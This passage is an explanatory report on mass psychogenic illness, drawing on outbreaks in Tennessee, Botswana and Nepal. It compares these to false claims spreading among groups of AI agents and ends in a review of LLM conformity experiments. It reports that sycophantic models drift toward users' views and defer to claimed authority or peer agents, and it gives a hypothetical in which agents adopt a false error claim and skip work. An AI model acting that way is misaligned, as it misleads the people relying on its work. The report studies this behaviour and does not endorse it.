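# Mass psychogenic illness and the spread of false beliefs among AI agents

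## What mass psychogenic illness is and how groups of AI agents work

Mass psychogenic illness is the rapid spread of symptoms through a group of people when no physical cause explains them. Those who fall ill usually blame a shared threat, such as a gas, spoiled food or a spirit. Doctors also call it mass sociogenic illness, and older texts use the name mass hysteria. *Mass Psychogenic Illness* (Jones, 2000) reports that descriptions go back more than 600 years. Across the nine outbreaks Jones pooled, 67 percent of the 1,571 patients had headaches, 46 percent had dizziness and 41 percent had nausea. The symptoms are real, and Wessely (2000), in *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness*, objects to the phrase "all in the mind" because identifiable processes in the body produce the suffering, and it can happen to people with no mental disorder.

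An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and reading and writing messages. Agents often work in groups, and a false claim that one of them makes can end up in the work of the others. This looks like an outbreak of mass psychogenic illness, though the resemblance may be superficial. Closed groups, authority figures and ambiguous threats often precede human outbreaks, and they may also predict when a false claim will spread among agents.

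### Two kinds of outbreak

The standard division of human outbreaks into two forms comes from *Mass hysteria* (Wessely, 1987), a review of published cases. In mass anxiety hysteria, people suddenly become acutely anxious and ill. Most are schoolchildren, the group was not under strain beforehand, and the illness spreads quickly as people see others fall ill. In mass motor hysteria, people twitch, have fits or fall into trances. It can affect people of any age, develops slowly out of existing tension and may last a long time. Observers can usually identify the first cases.

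*A case report of mass conversion disorder* (Khatiwada, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent outbreak of the motor kind at a village secondary school in eastern Nepal, where 25 of 170 girls fell ill over six weeks. The girls cried, collapsed and made abnormal movements for half an hour to five hours, mostly around the mathematics lesson. Teachers hit pupils for mistakes in that lesson, and pupils also told a story about a girl who had died near the washroom. Such outbreaks happen in wealthier countries too. *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* recounts how 19 young people, all but one of them adolescents, developed tics at a school in Le Roy, New York, in 2011 and 2012.

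Real cases do not always fit one type or the other. The Nepalese outbreak began with four girls in one social group who collapsed almost together, and three more followed the same day after contact with them. The symptoms were those of a motor outbreak, but they spread as quickly as in an anxiety outbreak. The two types are probably best treated as the ends of a range.

### The nocebo effect

Expecting harm can produce symptoms. Researchers call this the nocebo effect, the reverse of the placebo effect. *How Does Observational Learning Produce Placebo Effects* classifies mass psychogenic illness as a form of the nocebo effect.

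Lorber, Mazzoni and Kirsch (2007), in *Illness by suggestion*, created something like a small outbreak in the laboratory. They described an inert substance to students as a suspected environmental toxin linked to four symptoms, all typical of real outbreaks, and randomly assigned some of the students to inhale it. Those who inhaled it reported a greater rise in symptoms than those who did not, and the rise was greater for the four listed symptoms than for others. The description therefore influenced which symptoms the students reported, not just whether they felt unwell.

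Half the students also watched a woman, secretly working with the experimenters, inhale the substance and act out the symptoms. This made women report more of the four symptoms but had no such effect on men, which seemed to explain why outbreaks affect more women. But *The effects of observation and gender on psychogenic symptoms* (Mazzoni, Foan and colleagues, 2010), which used a similar set-up, found that watching someone fall ill raised symptoms regardless of gender. Being with a person of one's own gender also raised symptoms, whether or not that person acted ill. Since the actor in the 2007 experiment was a woman, the earlier result may be partly due to her being the same gender as the women who watched.

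The effect is moderate in size. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a 2026 review, cites pooled experiments on healthy people in which a verbal suggestion alone raised pain by about 0.63 standard deviations. The effect can also persist for at least a week. In *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects*, Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) trained 104 volunteers to expect worse pain after a certain signal by secretly turning up the heat on their arms whenever it appeared. When the experimenters then kept the heat the same throughout, volunteers still rated it about 11 points higher on a 100-point scale after the signal, and about 9 points higher a week later. Among people with long-term illnesses, however, *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* found the results "neither universal nor consistent".

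Raw counts of symptoms can overstate the effect of expectation. More than a third of the people who received a placebo in COVID-19 vaccine trials reported adverse events such as headache and fatigue, according to CIDRAP's *Most side effects noted in COVID vaccine trials*, but some of them would have had a headache that day anyway. The experiments therefore compare people who differ only in what they have learned to expect, which is not possible in a real outbreak.

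### Why the diagnosis needs a search

The nocebo effect explains how an outbreak could happen without a poison, but it can't establish that a particular outbreak happened that way. Carbon monoxide also causes headache, dizziness and nausea, and no blood test or scan detects mass psychogenic illness. Investigators have to look for a physical cause because the definition requires that there isn't one.

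Researchers disagree about how thoroughly to look for other causes before diagnosing mass psychogenic illness. Khatiwada and colleagues call it a diagnosis of exclusion, one that doctors reach by eliminating the alternatives, yet they relied on physical examinations and the pattern of the outbreak and ordered no laboratory tests. Jones denies that it is simply a diagnosis of exclusion. He wants basic tests, but he also counts the pattern as evidence, especially line-of-sight spread, in which people fall ill after seeing or hearing others who are ill. In the literature, he found few confirmed poisonings in which patients had almost no abnormal findings and investigators could not quickly find the source.

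Jones notes that the index case, the first person to fall ill, may have a different illness from everyone else, because there was no group phenomenon yet when that person felt sick. A real fault, a real smell or an ordinary virus can start an outbreak that is psychogenic from the second patient on.

### The Tennessee outbreak of 1998

Jones, Craig and colleagues (2000) helped investigate an outbreak at Warren County High School in McMinnville, Tennessee, and described it in *Mass Psychogenic Illness Attributed to Toxic Exposure at a High School*. Few outbreaks have been investigated as thoroughly. The school had 1,825 students and 140 staff in a four-year-old building. The county had no other high school and only one hospital.

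On Thursday, November 12, a teacher noticed a smell like gasoline in her classroom about 15 minutes after she arrived. Soon she had a headache, nausea, dizziness and shortness of breath. Several of her students developed similar symptoms, and more reported them as the class was leaving the room. Then the fire alarm sounded throughout the school. Outside, many students and staff watched firefighters, police and ambulance crews arrive from three counties and saw the crews take the teacher and several students away. That day 100 people went to the emergency room: 80 students, 19 staff members and a relative who had come to collect a child. The hospital kept 38 of them overnight and sent them all home the next morning.

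Over the next two days the fire department, the gas company and state safety officials examined the building and found nothing wrong. The school reopened on Monday. On Tuesday morning several students reported symptoms severe enough that someone called ambulances, the building emptied again, and 71 people went to the emergency room.

The principal then called in one government agency after another. Investigators surveyed the area from the air, explored nearby caves, drilled core samples around the school and took more than 220 air samples. They tested water, waste and wipes from surfaces. A federal laboratory analyzed blood from 98 people and urine from 100 for solvents, pesticides, mercury and other poisons. None of this revealed a cause. The investigators did find traces of a pesticide between the inner and outer walls, but this was no surprise because builders had used it during construction.

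The first teacher may well have smelled something real, because several floor drains in her classroom had dried out, and the water in such drains keeps gas from coming up into the room. But dry drains in one room cannot account for the other cases. People in the first wave fell ill in 36 classrooms served by several independent ventilation systems. Six people fell ill outdoors, four at home, and two while visiting students in the hospital. Workers refilled the drains after the first day, so gas could no longer enter that way when the second wave came. Reports of the smell were also inconsistent, with 120 people using more than 30 different words for it and placing it in more than 31 locations.

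A month later the investigators gave a questionnaire to 284 students in 16 classrooms, the first teacher's and 15 others chosen at random. Of these students, 71 had been ill. The table gives the share who fell ill among students with and without each factor. The relative risk is the first share divided by the second.

| Factor | Ill, with the factor | Ill, without it | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
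| Reported an odor | 44 of 90 | 27 of 194 | 3.5 |
| Knew a classmate was ill | 47 of 103 | 24 of 181 | 3.4 |
| Female | 55 of 166 | 16 of 118 | 2.4 |
| Saw another ill person | 42 of 106 | 29 of 178 | 2.4 |

Where a student had been before the alarm made no difference to who fell ill, and neither did age or grade. The finding on location is the survey's strongest evidence against a gas, which would have affected some rooms more than others. The rows of the table are weaker evidence than they look, because students answered after a month of heavy news coverage, and those who had been ill had more reason to remember a smell or an ill friend. The analysis also tested each factor separately, so the effects of friendship, gender and seeing others collapse may overlap. Seeing someone else ill was a risk factor but not a requirement, since 29 of the 71 ill students had not seen anyone else ill.

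The outbreak subsided after officials announced that the tests were normal and the school was safe, without publicly calling the illness psychogenic. But the belief in a poison persisted. More than a month later, local media were still reporting on people who blamed the school for their headaches, and there was talk of a cover-up.

### How a group of agents works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Engineers make an agent by running the model in a loop. Software gives the model a task and tools, such as web search, a command line or a way to send messages. The model produces a next step, such as a command that runs a test. The software runs the command, adds the result to the text and gives it all back to the model, which produces another step.

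An agent's context is all the text it is given at a particular step. In ordinary use, the model's training is over and it does not change during the work, so anything the agent has learned about the task is in its context or in a file it can open. Contexts have a maximum length. When a long job fills one up, the software drops the older text or replaces it with a summary, which the model often writes. Summaries lose details. For example, "The save failed, perhaps because the network was slow" can become "saving does not work".

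Suppose twenty agents are repairing a large program. A coordinator agent assigns their tasks and collects their results. One agent tries to save a record to a database and gets an error because the network has failed for a few seconds. It writes in the group's shared notes that the database is read-only. This agent is the index case, the first to state a claim that later spreads. A second agent reads the note, skips its own attempt to save, and reports to the coordinator that the database is read-only. The coordinator passes this on to the other eighteen as fact.

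By then the claim has spread through a file, a message and an instruction. The file matters mainly because it lasts. Many systems also have a memory, a store of notes that the software retrieves in later sessions, so an agent that starts work the next morning can pick up the claim from an agent that is no longer running. In McMinnville, by contrast, the rumor lasted only while people, or at least newspapers, kept repeating it.

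In this report, an agent believes a claim when it states the claim and acts on it. The second agent above reports that the database is read-only and works around it, so it believes the claim. An agent that copies the note into a list of open problems but then saves its records as usual does not. This definition doesn't imply that agents experience anything. Researchers can test for a belief by restarting an agent from a saved context, deleting the note, and seeing whether the next step changes. They can't run the same kind of test on a human outbreak, for example by repeating the events of November 12, 1998 without the ambulances.

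The twenty agents may also all be copies of one model, differing only in their contexts and in the randomness that most systems leave in the choice of words. They are therefore more alike than twenty students who agree that they smell gas. If the copies agree about an error message, each may have misread it in the same way without the belief spreading between them. This shared cause looks very much like contagion to anyone who only counts how many agents hold the belief.

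### Spreading symptoms and spreading claims

In a human outbreak, symptoms spread through the bodies of anxious people. *Interpersonal physiological and psychological synchrony predict the social transmission of nocebo hyperalgesia* (Mostafa, McNair and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that showed this happening along chains of people. All of them were told that an electrical device on the forearm could make heat more painful, though it did nothing during the test. The first person in each chain felt 54°C when a colored square signaled that the device was on and 45°C when it was off. The second person watched, then sat in the same seat and got 45°C every time. The third person watched the second and also got only 45°C.

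The second and third people still rated the heat at about 43 out of 100 with the device "on" and 36 with it "off". The third had never seen anyone receive the hotter stimulus, so one person's nocebo effect had set off another's. The experimenters also recorded small changes in sweating, a sign of arousal. On one of their two measures, the effect in the observer was stronger when the pair's sweating had risen and fallen together more closely. Stress hormones may also be involved, since *Priming the Brain Before Chemotherapy* describes experiments that linked negative suggestions to a rise in cortisol.

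A frightened person may breathe too fast, become dizzy, and take the dizziness as proof that the threat is real. This loop is powerful because each new symptom seems to confirm the explanation. Agents don't have physical symptoms, but their beliefs might create misleading evidence through their work. For example, if agents stop saving to the database, the next agent to look will find no new records there. How often this happens is an empirical question.

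The comparison with agents concerns only the spread of an explanation. At Warren County High School, both the symptoms and the idea that something toxic was in the building spread, but they did not always go together. When investigators asked 99 of the ill people what had caused their illness, 67 blamed fumes or another toxic substance at the school and 28 were not sure. Some administrators and emergency workers noticed an odor and stayed well. The idea of a poison also outlasted most of the symptoms.

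Words can help bring on symptoms in humans, which makes the comparison with AI agents less far-fetched than it might be. In *Positive social modeling attenuates nocebo side effects*, Saunders, Tan and colleagues (2025) warned 160 volunteers that a new drug might cause headaches and dizziness. Those who then took a dummy capsule reported more severe symptoms than those who took nothing. Some of the capsule-takers also met a supposed fellow participant who complained of a headache and dizziness, but this did not significantly increase the effect of the warning. People don't need to be in the same room, either. In *Mass Psychogenic Illness*, Tarafder, Khan and colleagues (2016) studied an outbreak among schoolgirls in Bangladesh and found that 11 percent of the 93 patients had fallen ill while watching television coverage at home. In both cases, though, the words and pictures had to act on a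 body before anyone was ill, whereas with agents there are only words.

This limits what can be predicted about agents from human cases. A condition from those cases can be assumed to carry over only if it exists among agents and works in a similar way. Someone must also have measured its effect on the spread of a claim, preferably by adding or removing only that condition.

Being female more than doubled the risk in Tennessee, but this factor fails the first check because agents have no sex. An urgent warning from a coordinator might be the counterpart of seeing an ambulance take a teacher away, but the ambulance presumably worked partly by frightening people, and it is doubtful that a warning would affect agents in the same way. Closed groups look more promising. Engineers can easily set up agents that read almost nothing except one another's messages, and hearing the same claim from several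 members of a group could mislead a person or an agent in much the same way. At best, this argument shows that closed groups pass the second check. Whether they pass the third depends on experiments in which researchers vary what agents hear from their peers and count how many change their answers.

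## Conditions that precede human outbreaks

Six conditions appear repeatedly in descriptions of outbreaks: a closed or cohesive group, an ambiguous threat such as a smell, prolonged stress that people cannot escape, a visible index case, authority figures whose response seems to confirm the threat, and publicity. Researchers have tested only the visible index case in randomized experiments. Evidence for the other five comes mostly from descriptions of single outbreaks and from case-control studies, which compare people who fell ill with people who did not.

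Anyone trying to predict outbreaks needs to know why one school had an outbreak and the next school had none. A case-control study within one school can only help explain why one girl there fell ill and her classmate did not.

### Closed and cohesive groups

According to Jones, half of all published outbreaks from 1973 to 1993 occurred in schools, 29 percent in factories, and 10 percent in towns and villages. This fits the idea that closed groups are at risk, but the figures cover only outbreaks that someone noticed and wrote up, and people are likely to notice when a class of children collapses. The link is also partly a matter of definition, because many doctors define mass psychogenic illness as spreading within a cohesive group and so may not diagnose it in an outbreak among strangers.

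The largest measured effect comes from a school outbreak in a Botswana village of about 3,500 people, which Siamisang, Phologolo and colleagues investigated in *Predictors of mass psychogenic illness in a junior secondary school* (2022). On Saturday, March 2, 2019, a healthy girl who boarded at the school found that she could not stand normally and her legs moved as if she were dancing. By Monday three more girls had similar symptoms, and within days 133 students were in the hospital. In May, while the outbreak continued, the investigators interviewed 142 girls who had been ill and 202 who had not.

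They reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of illness in a group are the number of ill people divided by the number of well people, and an odds ratio is the odds among people with some factor divided by the odds among people without it. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups. The table gives the ratios after adjustment for the other factors, with the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

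| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding at the school | 13.2 | 4.7–37.0 |
| Had seen a psychologist or social worker | 2.6 | 1.5–4.5 |
| Contact with sick peers | 2.3 | 1.2–4.6 |
| Contact with a spiritual healer | 2.0 | 1.1–3.3 |
| History of traumatic events | 1.8 | 1.0–3.1 |
| Good relationship with teachers | 1.0 | 0.3–3.4 |

Boarding stands out, with an odds ratio of 13.2. Half of the 272 boarders in the study fell ill, compared with 6 of the 72 day students (8 percent), a sixfold difference in risk before any adjustment. The odds ratio makes the difference look larger because odds ratios exceed risk ratios by a wide margin when an illness is common.

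The reason boarders were at higher risk is less clear. They lived in a closed group, but they were also away from their families and spent more hours near girls who were ill. Something harmful in the dormitories would also have affected them most. Since every girl in the study attended the same school, the result doesn't show that boarding schools have more outbreaks than day schools.

Friendship within a group may matter as well. In June 1962, workers at a dressmaking plant in the southern United States came to believe that insects from a shipment of foreign material were biting them. Colligan, Urtes and colleagues (1979) report that 59 women and three men had nausea, fainting and headaches, which the workers blamed on the bites. Alan Kerckhoff and Kurt Back, who studied this "June bug" outbreak, asked workers to name their friends and mapped the answers. By their account, the earliest patients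 tended to have few friends in the plant, the illness then spread between friends, and finally it spread widely, largely regardless of who knew whom.

If that is right, close ties helped spread the illness but did little to start it. *Psychogenic epidemics and work*, a review of workplace outbreaks, also describes the new belief as spreading through "sociometric channels", meaning ties such as friendship. One weakness of the map is that friends in a factory often work near each other on the same shift, so a worker who fell ill after her friend may simply have been close enough to see it happen.

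### An ambiguous threat

Most evidence about smells comes from outbreaks that began with one, so it can't show how often a strange smell is not followed by an outbreak. Page and colleagues did better by starting from chemical incidents in the United Kingdom. They randomly selected 280 of 747 eligible incidents from a 15-month period in 2007 and 2008 and judged each against a set of criteria, according to *Neurology Reviews* (2018). They classified 19 as probable or highly probable mass psychogenic illness. These 19 were more likely than the rest to involve an odor other than smoke and to take place in a school or health care facility.

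The contrast with smoke makes sense, since people who smell smoke usually have a good idea of what is happening. But 19 cases is a small sample, and the investigators considered only six of them highly probable. Their criteria also required a social connection between at least two of the affected people, so the study isn't independent evidence that connected groups are more at risk.

A smell alone rarely starts an outbreak, and people also seem to need a believable explanation for it. At a secondary school in Singapore in 1985, 65 students and a teacher developed chills, headaches, nausea and breathlessness after several students noticed an unusual smell. A rumor was already going around that gas from a nearby construction site had entered the school. The investigator, Goh, reported that students who believed the rumor fell ill and those who were indifferent to it did not. It is also possible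 that some students fell ill first, since feeling sick would have given them a good reason to believe the rumor.

Threats other than smells can also precede outbreaks. Workers in the June bug outbreak feared insects, and students in many Nepalese outbreaks feared spirits. In each case, people couldn't easily check the threat. Participants in the inhalation experiment by Lorber and colleagues couldn't easily check the supposed toxin either, although the warning about it was quite specific. The experiment is therefore evidence that a threat people cannot check can cause symptoms, but it did not compare vague warnings with precise ones.

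### Prolonged stress without escape

Many recorded outbreaks occurred in harsh places. From the 15th to the 19th century, fits and trances spread through European convents. Families had forced girls into these convents, where superiors punished minor offenses with flogging. At a girls' school in Basel in 1893, students shook and convulsed, recovered after school hours, and relapsed when they returned to the grounds. In the 1980s, an outbreak at a strict religious boarding school in a remote part of Malaysia affected 36 girls over five years and ended when they moved to a more liberal school.

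Factories show a similar pattern. Colligan and Murphy (1979), in *Mass psychogenic illness in organization*, reviewed 16 outbreaks, seven at workplaces and nine at schools. They listed regimentation, repetitive work at a fixed pace, unwanted overtime and poor relations with management as possible causes. The June bug outbreak happened during a peak production month. According to Colligan and colleagues, the workers who fell ill had worked more overtime than the others, trusted their supervisors less, and were more often their family's only earner. A woman whose family lived on her wages could hardly leave. Many other factories in 1962 also had overtime and unpopular supervisors, but no one counted how many of them had no outbreak.

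In *Characteristics of Adolescents Affected by Mass Psychogenic Illness Outbreaks in Schools* (2020), Sapkota, Brunet and Kirmayer looked for signs of stress in individual students. At 12 public schools in rural Nepal, they compared 193 students who had recently had episodes of *chhopne*, or spirit possession, with 186 who never had. During these episodes, students typically fell to the ground and writhed, shouted and cried for minutes or hours.

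Students who reported more physical abuse in childhood were more likely to be affected. Each extra point on the abuse scale raised the odds by about 7 percent, so a difference of ten points would roughly double them. Each point on a scale of depressive symptoms also raised the odds by 7 percent, and each point of post-traumatic stress by 3 percent. When the researchers put all 15 of their variables into one model, none had a statistically significant effect.

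This weakly supports the idea that stressed individuals are more susceptible, but it hardly tests whether stressful conditions in a school make an outbreak more likely. The researchers found most of the unaffected students by asking each affected student to name a friend in the same class. Both groups therefore had the same teachers and punishments and much the same background, so comparing them can't show the effect of any of these. Both had also lived through Nepal's earthquakes a few months earlier, and 38 percent of the unaffected students scored above the cutoff for post-traumatic stress.

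*Chhopne* in children happens almost entirely at school, even though some of the abuse may take place at home, so symptoms may not always appear where stress is worst. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that school may be a safer place for an abused child to show distress and get help.

In Botswana, a history of trauma and earlier visits to a psychologist or social worker were both associated with a higher risk of illness, but scores on brief screening tests for anxiety and depression did not differ significantly between ill and well boarders. The dormitories may also have been a source of stress. Among 136 boarders in each group, 57 of those who fell ill thought the lighting was good, compared with 107 of those who stayed well. But the interviews took place two months into the outbreak, so a girl who had collapsed in her dormitory may have found it darker and less safe afterwards.

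Wessely divides outbreaks into an anxious kind and a motor kind. If this division is right, stress also can't be a general requirement, because the anxious kind occurs in groups that were not under strain beforehand. The outbreaks in Nepal and Botswana were mainly of the motor kind.

### A visible index case

Watching another person fall ill is the condition with the best evidence. Lorber and colleagues randomly assigned which students would watch this happen, so differences in friendship or background cannot easily explain why the women who watched reported more of the expected symptoms. Changes in the students' reports also matched changes in their behavior, which the experimenters observed discreetly. This makes it less likely that students were just telling the experimenters what they wanted to hear.

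In their follow-up, Mazzoni and colleagues found that watching affected both men and women. They also asked about four symptoms that the volunteers had not been told to expect, which let them separate the effect of watching from women's general tendency to report more physical symptoms. Saunders and colleagues, however, found no significant added effect of seeing someone complain.

Estimates from real outbreaks are fairly similar. The odds ratio for contact with sick peers was 2.3 in Botswana, and Siamisang and colleagues cite an Ethiopian study in which students who had seen affected classmates were 2.9 times as likely to fall ill. In Tennessee the risk was 2.4 times as high. Selective memory probably inflates all three figures, but the experiments make it hard to attribute the whole effect to it.

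Even so, most people who see an ill person stay well. The unaffected students in Nepal had seen about as many episodes as their affected friends. Scores on a questionnaire about how easily students caught other people's emotions didn't distinguish the two groups either (odds ratio 1.02 per point, interval 0.99 to 1.04).

The status of the first person to fall ill could affect how an outbreak spreads. In MDLinx's *This condition impacts large groups of people simultaneously*, the psychiatrist Gary Small says that a leader who faints at school will influence others more. This is plausible, and some doctors consider spread from older or higher-status students to younger ones typical of outbreaks. The June bug outbreak doesn't fit this pattern very well, because its earliest patients had few friends.

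### Authority figures and alarming responses

Many outbreaks grow after a dramatic response by people who are supposed to know whether there is danger. At an army barracks in California in 1988, male recruits had trouble breathing when the smell of brush fires filled the air. Medics misjudged how ill some of them were and resuscitated recruits who didn't need it. Recruits who saw the resuscitations, or saw others with symptoms, were three times as likely to report symptoms. This figure combines the effects of seeing resuscitations and seeing sick comrades.

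Adults can also spread alarm before anyone is ill. Before an outbreak that affected more than 355 students at a school in Hong Kong, several teachers had talked to their classes about a recent gas scare at a nearby school. Some told the children what to do if the gas reached them.

In Botswana, officials decided on the Wednesday after the first case to send the ill students to a hospital about 130 kilometers away. The number of ill students then rose sharply, and 120 of them went. The decision may have convinced other girls that the danger was real. But the outbreak was already growing, and some girls may have kept quiet about their symptoms until help was available.

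Seventy percent of the ill girls had been in contact with a spiritual healer, compared with 52 percent of the others. A healer who blames a spirit confirms the threat. But this comparison has a similar problem, since some girls may have gone to a healer because they were already ill.

An alarming response may contribute to an outbreak even among people who don't trust those in charge. Good relations with teachers made no difference in Botswana, and the June bug patients had less faith in their supervisors than their colleagues did. Because of this risk, the CDC, the main US public health agency, advises emergency crews against using sirens and flashing lights near an affected plant. This is a sensible precaution, but no experiment has varied how an authority responds and counted who became ill. Of the six conditions, this one and publicity have the weakest evidence.

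### Publicity

Publicity can spread an outbreak to people who have never met the first person affected. In March and April 1983, 947 residents of the West Bank reported fainting, headaches, abdominal pain and dizziness over 15 days, amid rumors and news reports of poison gas. The illness began in schools and spread to several neighboring villages.

In Le Roy, New York, news reports presented the students' tics as a mystery and suggested they might have an environmental or autoimmune cause. Jonathan Mink, a neurologist whose center examined most of the patients, told a conference that many of the girls had posted videos or detailed descriptions of their symptoms online. *Neurology Reviews* reports his view that social media may have helped the symptoms spread by letting people see them beyond the school.

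Large and strange outbreaks attract more news coverage, so heavy coverage of a large outbreak doesn't show that the coverage made it large. News also affects which outbreaks researchers study. Sapkota and colleagues found their 12 schools through national newspapers and word of mouth, so an outbreak that no newspaper mentioned was less likely to enter their study. This alone could make publicity look like a normal part of outbreaks.

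### Whether some people are predisposed

Bartholomew and Wessely argue that mass psychogenic illness requires no particular predisposition and that anyone can have it in the right circumstances. They point to decades of contradictory results. Affected workers at a fish-packing plant scored higher than their colleagues on a test of extroversion, while affected workers at an electronics plant scored lower. One study linked illness to the death of someone close in early childhood, but a later study by the same lead researcher did not confirm the link.

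The newer studies mostly agree with them about personality. The strongest candidate in Nepal was hypnotizability. The researchers measured it by playing a recorded hypnosis session and counting how many suggestions each student followed. Each point raised the odds of illness by 21 percent (interval 7 to 36 percent), but this effect was also no longer significant in the full model. Two earlier studies had found that hypnotizability did not differ significantly between affected and unaffected children.

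In an exploratory analysis of the same data, students who were highly hypnotizable and had also felt strongly detached from reality during a past trauma had a 73 percent chance of being in the affected group. That figure is high partly because the researchers recruited students so that just over half were affected. In a school where 15 percent of girls fall ill, as in the eastern Nepalese outbreak that Khatiwada and colleagues described, girls with both traits would have about a 31 percent chance of falling ill. That is about double the average, but more than two thirds of them would still stay well.

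The excess of female patients is a more serious challenge to Bartholomew and Wessely. Colligan and Murphy found that 93 percent of those affected were female in 15 of their 16 outbreaks. Nautilus' *Why does mass hysteria affect mostly women* reports that Bartholomew's own collection of 800 outbreaks since 1566 also has a strong female majority.

The high share of women among patients partly reflects who was in the building. Most of the June bug cases came from the first shift, where about four fifths of the workers were women. If men and women on that shift had been equally at risk, about 50 of the 62 patients would have been women, but 59 were. The mix of people present explains much less at the school Khatiwada and colleagues studied, where none of the 280 boys fell ill.

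Diagnosis may add to the imbalance. Bartholomew and Wessely list a majority of female patients as one of the features that help doctors recognize mass psychogenic illness, so doctors who follow them will be slower to diagnose it in a group of men. Slower diagnosis in men cannot explain why only the girls collapse at a school. The girls there may have faced different pressures, or they may have mostly watched and sat with other girls, which would fit the finding by Mazzoni and colleagues that a companion of the same gender increases symptoms.

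Bartholomew and Wessely are probably right that no known personality trait predicts who will fall ill. But their broader claim goes too far if it means that everyone in a group has the same risk, because gender predicts illness in many outbreaks, even if the reason turns out to be social.

### Why prediction is weak

Even if all six conditions raise the risk, it would still be hard to predict which school will have the next outbreak, because researchers start with schools that have already had one. They can report how many of those schools were closed communities under stress, but they rarely know how many such schools had no outbreak.

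Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 schools, of which 3,000 are closed and under stress. Ten schools have an outbreak in a given year, and nine of them are closed and under stress.

| Invented example | Outbreak | No outbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and under stress | 9 | 2,991 | 3,000 |
| Other schools | 1 | 6,999 | 7,000 |

Only 9 of the 3,000 closed, stressed schools, or 0.3 percent, have an outbreak that year, so an official who warned all of them would be wrong about 2,991. This is true even though the condition is present in 90 percent of outbreaks and multiplies the risk by 21 (9 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 7,000).

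The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which gives the chance of an outbreak when the condition is present:

$$P(\text{outbreak} \mid \text{condition}) = \frac{P(\text{condition} \mid \text{outbreak}) \times P(\text{outbreak})}{P(\text{condition})}$$

With the invented numbers, this is 0.9 × 0.001 ÷ 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3 percent. Studies of outbreaks can estimate only the first term on the right, the 0.9. If 9,000 of the 10,000 schools were closed and under stress, the condition would still be present in 90 percent of outbreaks, but the result would fall to 0.1 percent. That is the risk for any school, so knowing that a school met the condition would not help predict an outbreak.

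Figures for the other two terms are hard to find. Keshishian (2009), in *Mass psychogenic illness and how to respond to incidents*, writes that outbreaks are "grossly underreported" and that no data exist on how often they happen. Sapkota and colleagues report more than 130 affected schools in Nepal in a decade, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many schools were unaffected. Some of the affected schools had repeated outbreaks for 10 to 12 years, so a past outbreak may be a better warning sign than any of the six conditions.

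Outbreaks are easier to predict once a trigger has appeared. A school may be strict for years, so its strictness doesn't show when an outbreak will happen, whereas a strange smell may precede one by perhaps an hour. Reported symptoms also make a psychogenic cause more likely. In the British study of chemical incidents, 7 percent of all incidents were probably psychogenic, compared with 16 percent of those in which people reported symptoms. But people who report symptoms already feel ill, so using symptoms this way is closer to diagnosis than to prediction.

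Researchers can count the groups of AI agents in which a false belief does not spread. They can give a thousand groups the same task, introduce a false claim into each, cut half of them off from outside information, and record how often the claim spreads in each half. They can also repeat the test with a single agent and vary only how many of its peers endorse the claim.

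## How one AI agent takes up a claim from others

A false claim can spread through a group only if individual agents take it up. In most experiments on this step, researchers tell one model what its supposed peers think instead of using a real group.

### From a message to an action

When the second agent in the database example opens the shared notes, the false claim enters its context, alongside the agent's instructions, command results and earlier output. The software usually labels these parts, but the model receives them all as text and produces a next step that is likely given the whole context. The claim may therefore affect the agent's answer, its actions or both.

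Most experiments on this process measure only the agent's answer, often a single word or letter. They show whether an agent states a claim, which is only part of believing it.

An agent's own answers also stay in its context. Once the second agent has written that the database is read-only, it bases its next step on a context that contains the claim twice, although both statements come from one source.

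### Why training may favor acceptance

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text. People later compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers do this to make the model helpful, but people may also prefer answers that agree with them. Models trained this way often shift toward a user's opinion whether or not it is correct, which researchers call sycophancy. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) cites studies in which models also deferred to claimed authority. A model that has learned to go along with users may well go along with other agents, whose messages often reach it in much the same form.

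There are other possible explanations. A model could learn to follow a majority just by learning to predict text, because when several people in ordinary text give the same answer, that answer is usually right. Its training text also includes many accounts of famous conformity experiments, and it might reproduce their results in a similar set-up.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, do not establish the cause. They found that models conformed less when their supposed peers were described as "chatbots" rather than "participants", and they suggest that training may teach models to trust people more than other machines. If so, the same training could make a model more agreeable toward users and more careful with other agents. They did not compare one model before and after this stage of training, which would be the best test.

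### The adoption curve

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how a model's answer depends on the number of peers who endorse a claim. The main test claims had the form "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", with different temperatures. The model could not look up the answer, and the experimenters could make the claim less plausible by raising the temperature.

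The prompt gave the claim and a line such as "4 of your 10 peers have already accepted this as true", and added that the other six had not weighed in. The model had to answer with one word, ADOPT or DECLINE. The experimenters varied the number of endorsing peers, *k*, from 0 to 10 and calculated the probability of adoption each time:

$$p_{\text{adopt}}(k) = \sigma(\ell_A - \ell_D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

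Before a language model produces a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Here ℓ_A is the score for the first piece of ADOPT and ℓ_D is the score for the first piece of DECLINE. The function σ turns the difference between them into the probability that the model would choose ADOPT if those two words were its only options. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives 0.88, and a lead of 2 for DECLINE gives 0.12.

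The probabilities form an S-shaped curve when plotted against *k*. The first few endorsements change the probability little, the next few change it a lot, and then the curve flattens again. The adoption threshold is the value of *k* at which the probability reaches 0.5. The experimenters drew a straight line between the two nearest measurements to find it, so it need not be a whole number. If even ten peers did not bring the probability to 0.5, they recorded a threshold of 11.

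Part of this shape comes from the formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference between the scores starts at −6 and rises by 1.5 with each endorsing peer. The probability is then 5 percent with two peers, 18 percent with three, 50 percent with four, 82 percent with five and 95 percent with six. σ turns the steady rise in the difference into an S-shaped rise in probability. The point where the curve crosses 0.5 and its steepness there are more informative than the S shape itself.

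The instructions may also have contributed. In the standard version of the experiment, the model played "Morgan, a reasonable person", and its instructions included the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too". A model that follows this instruction will produce something like a threshold.

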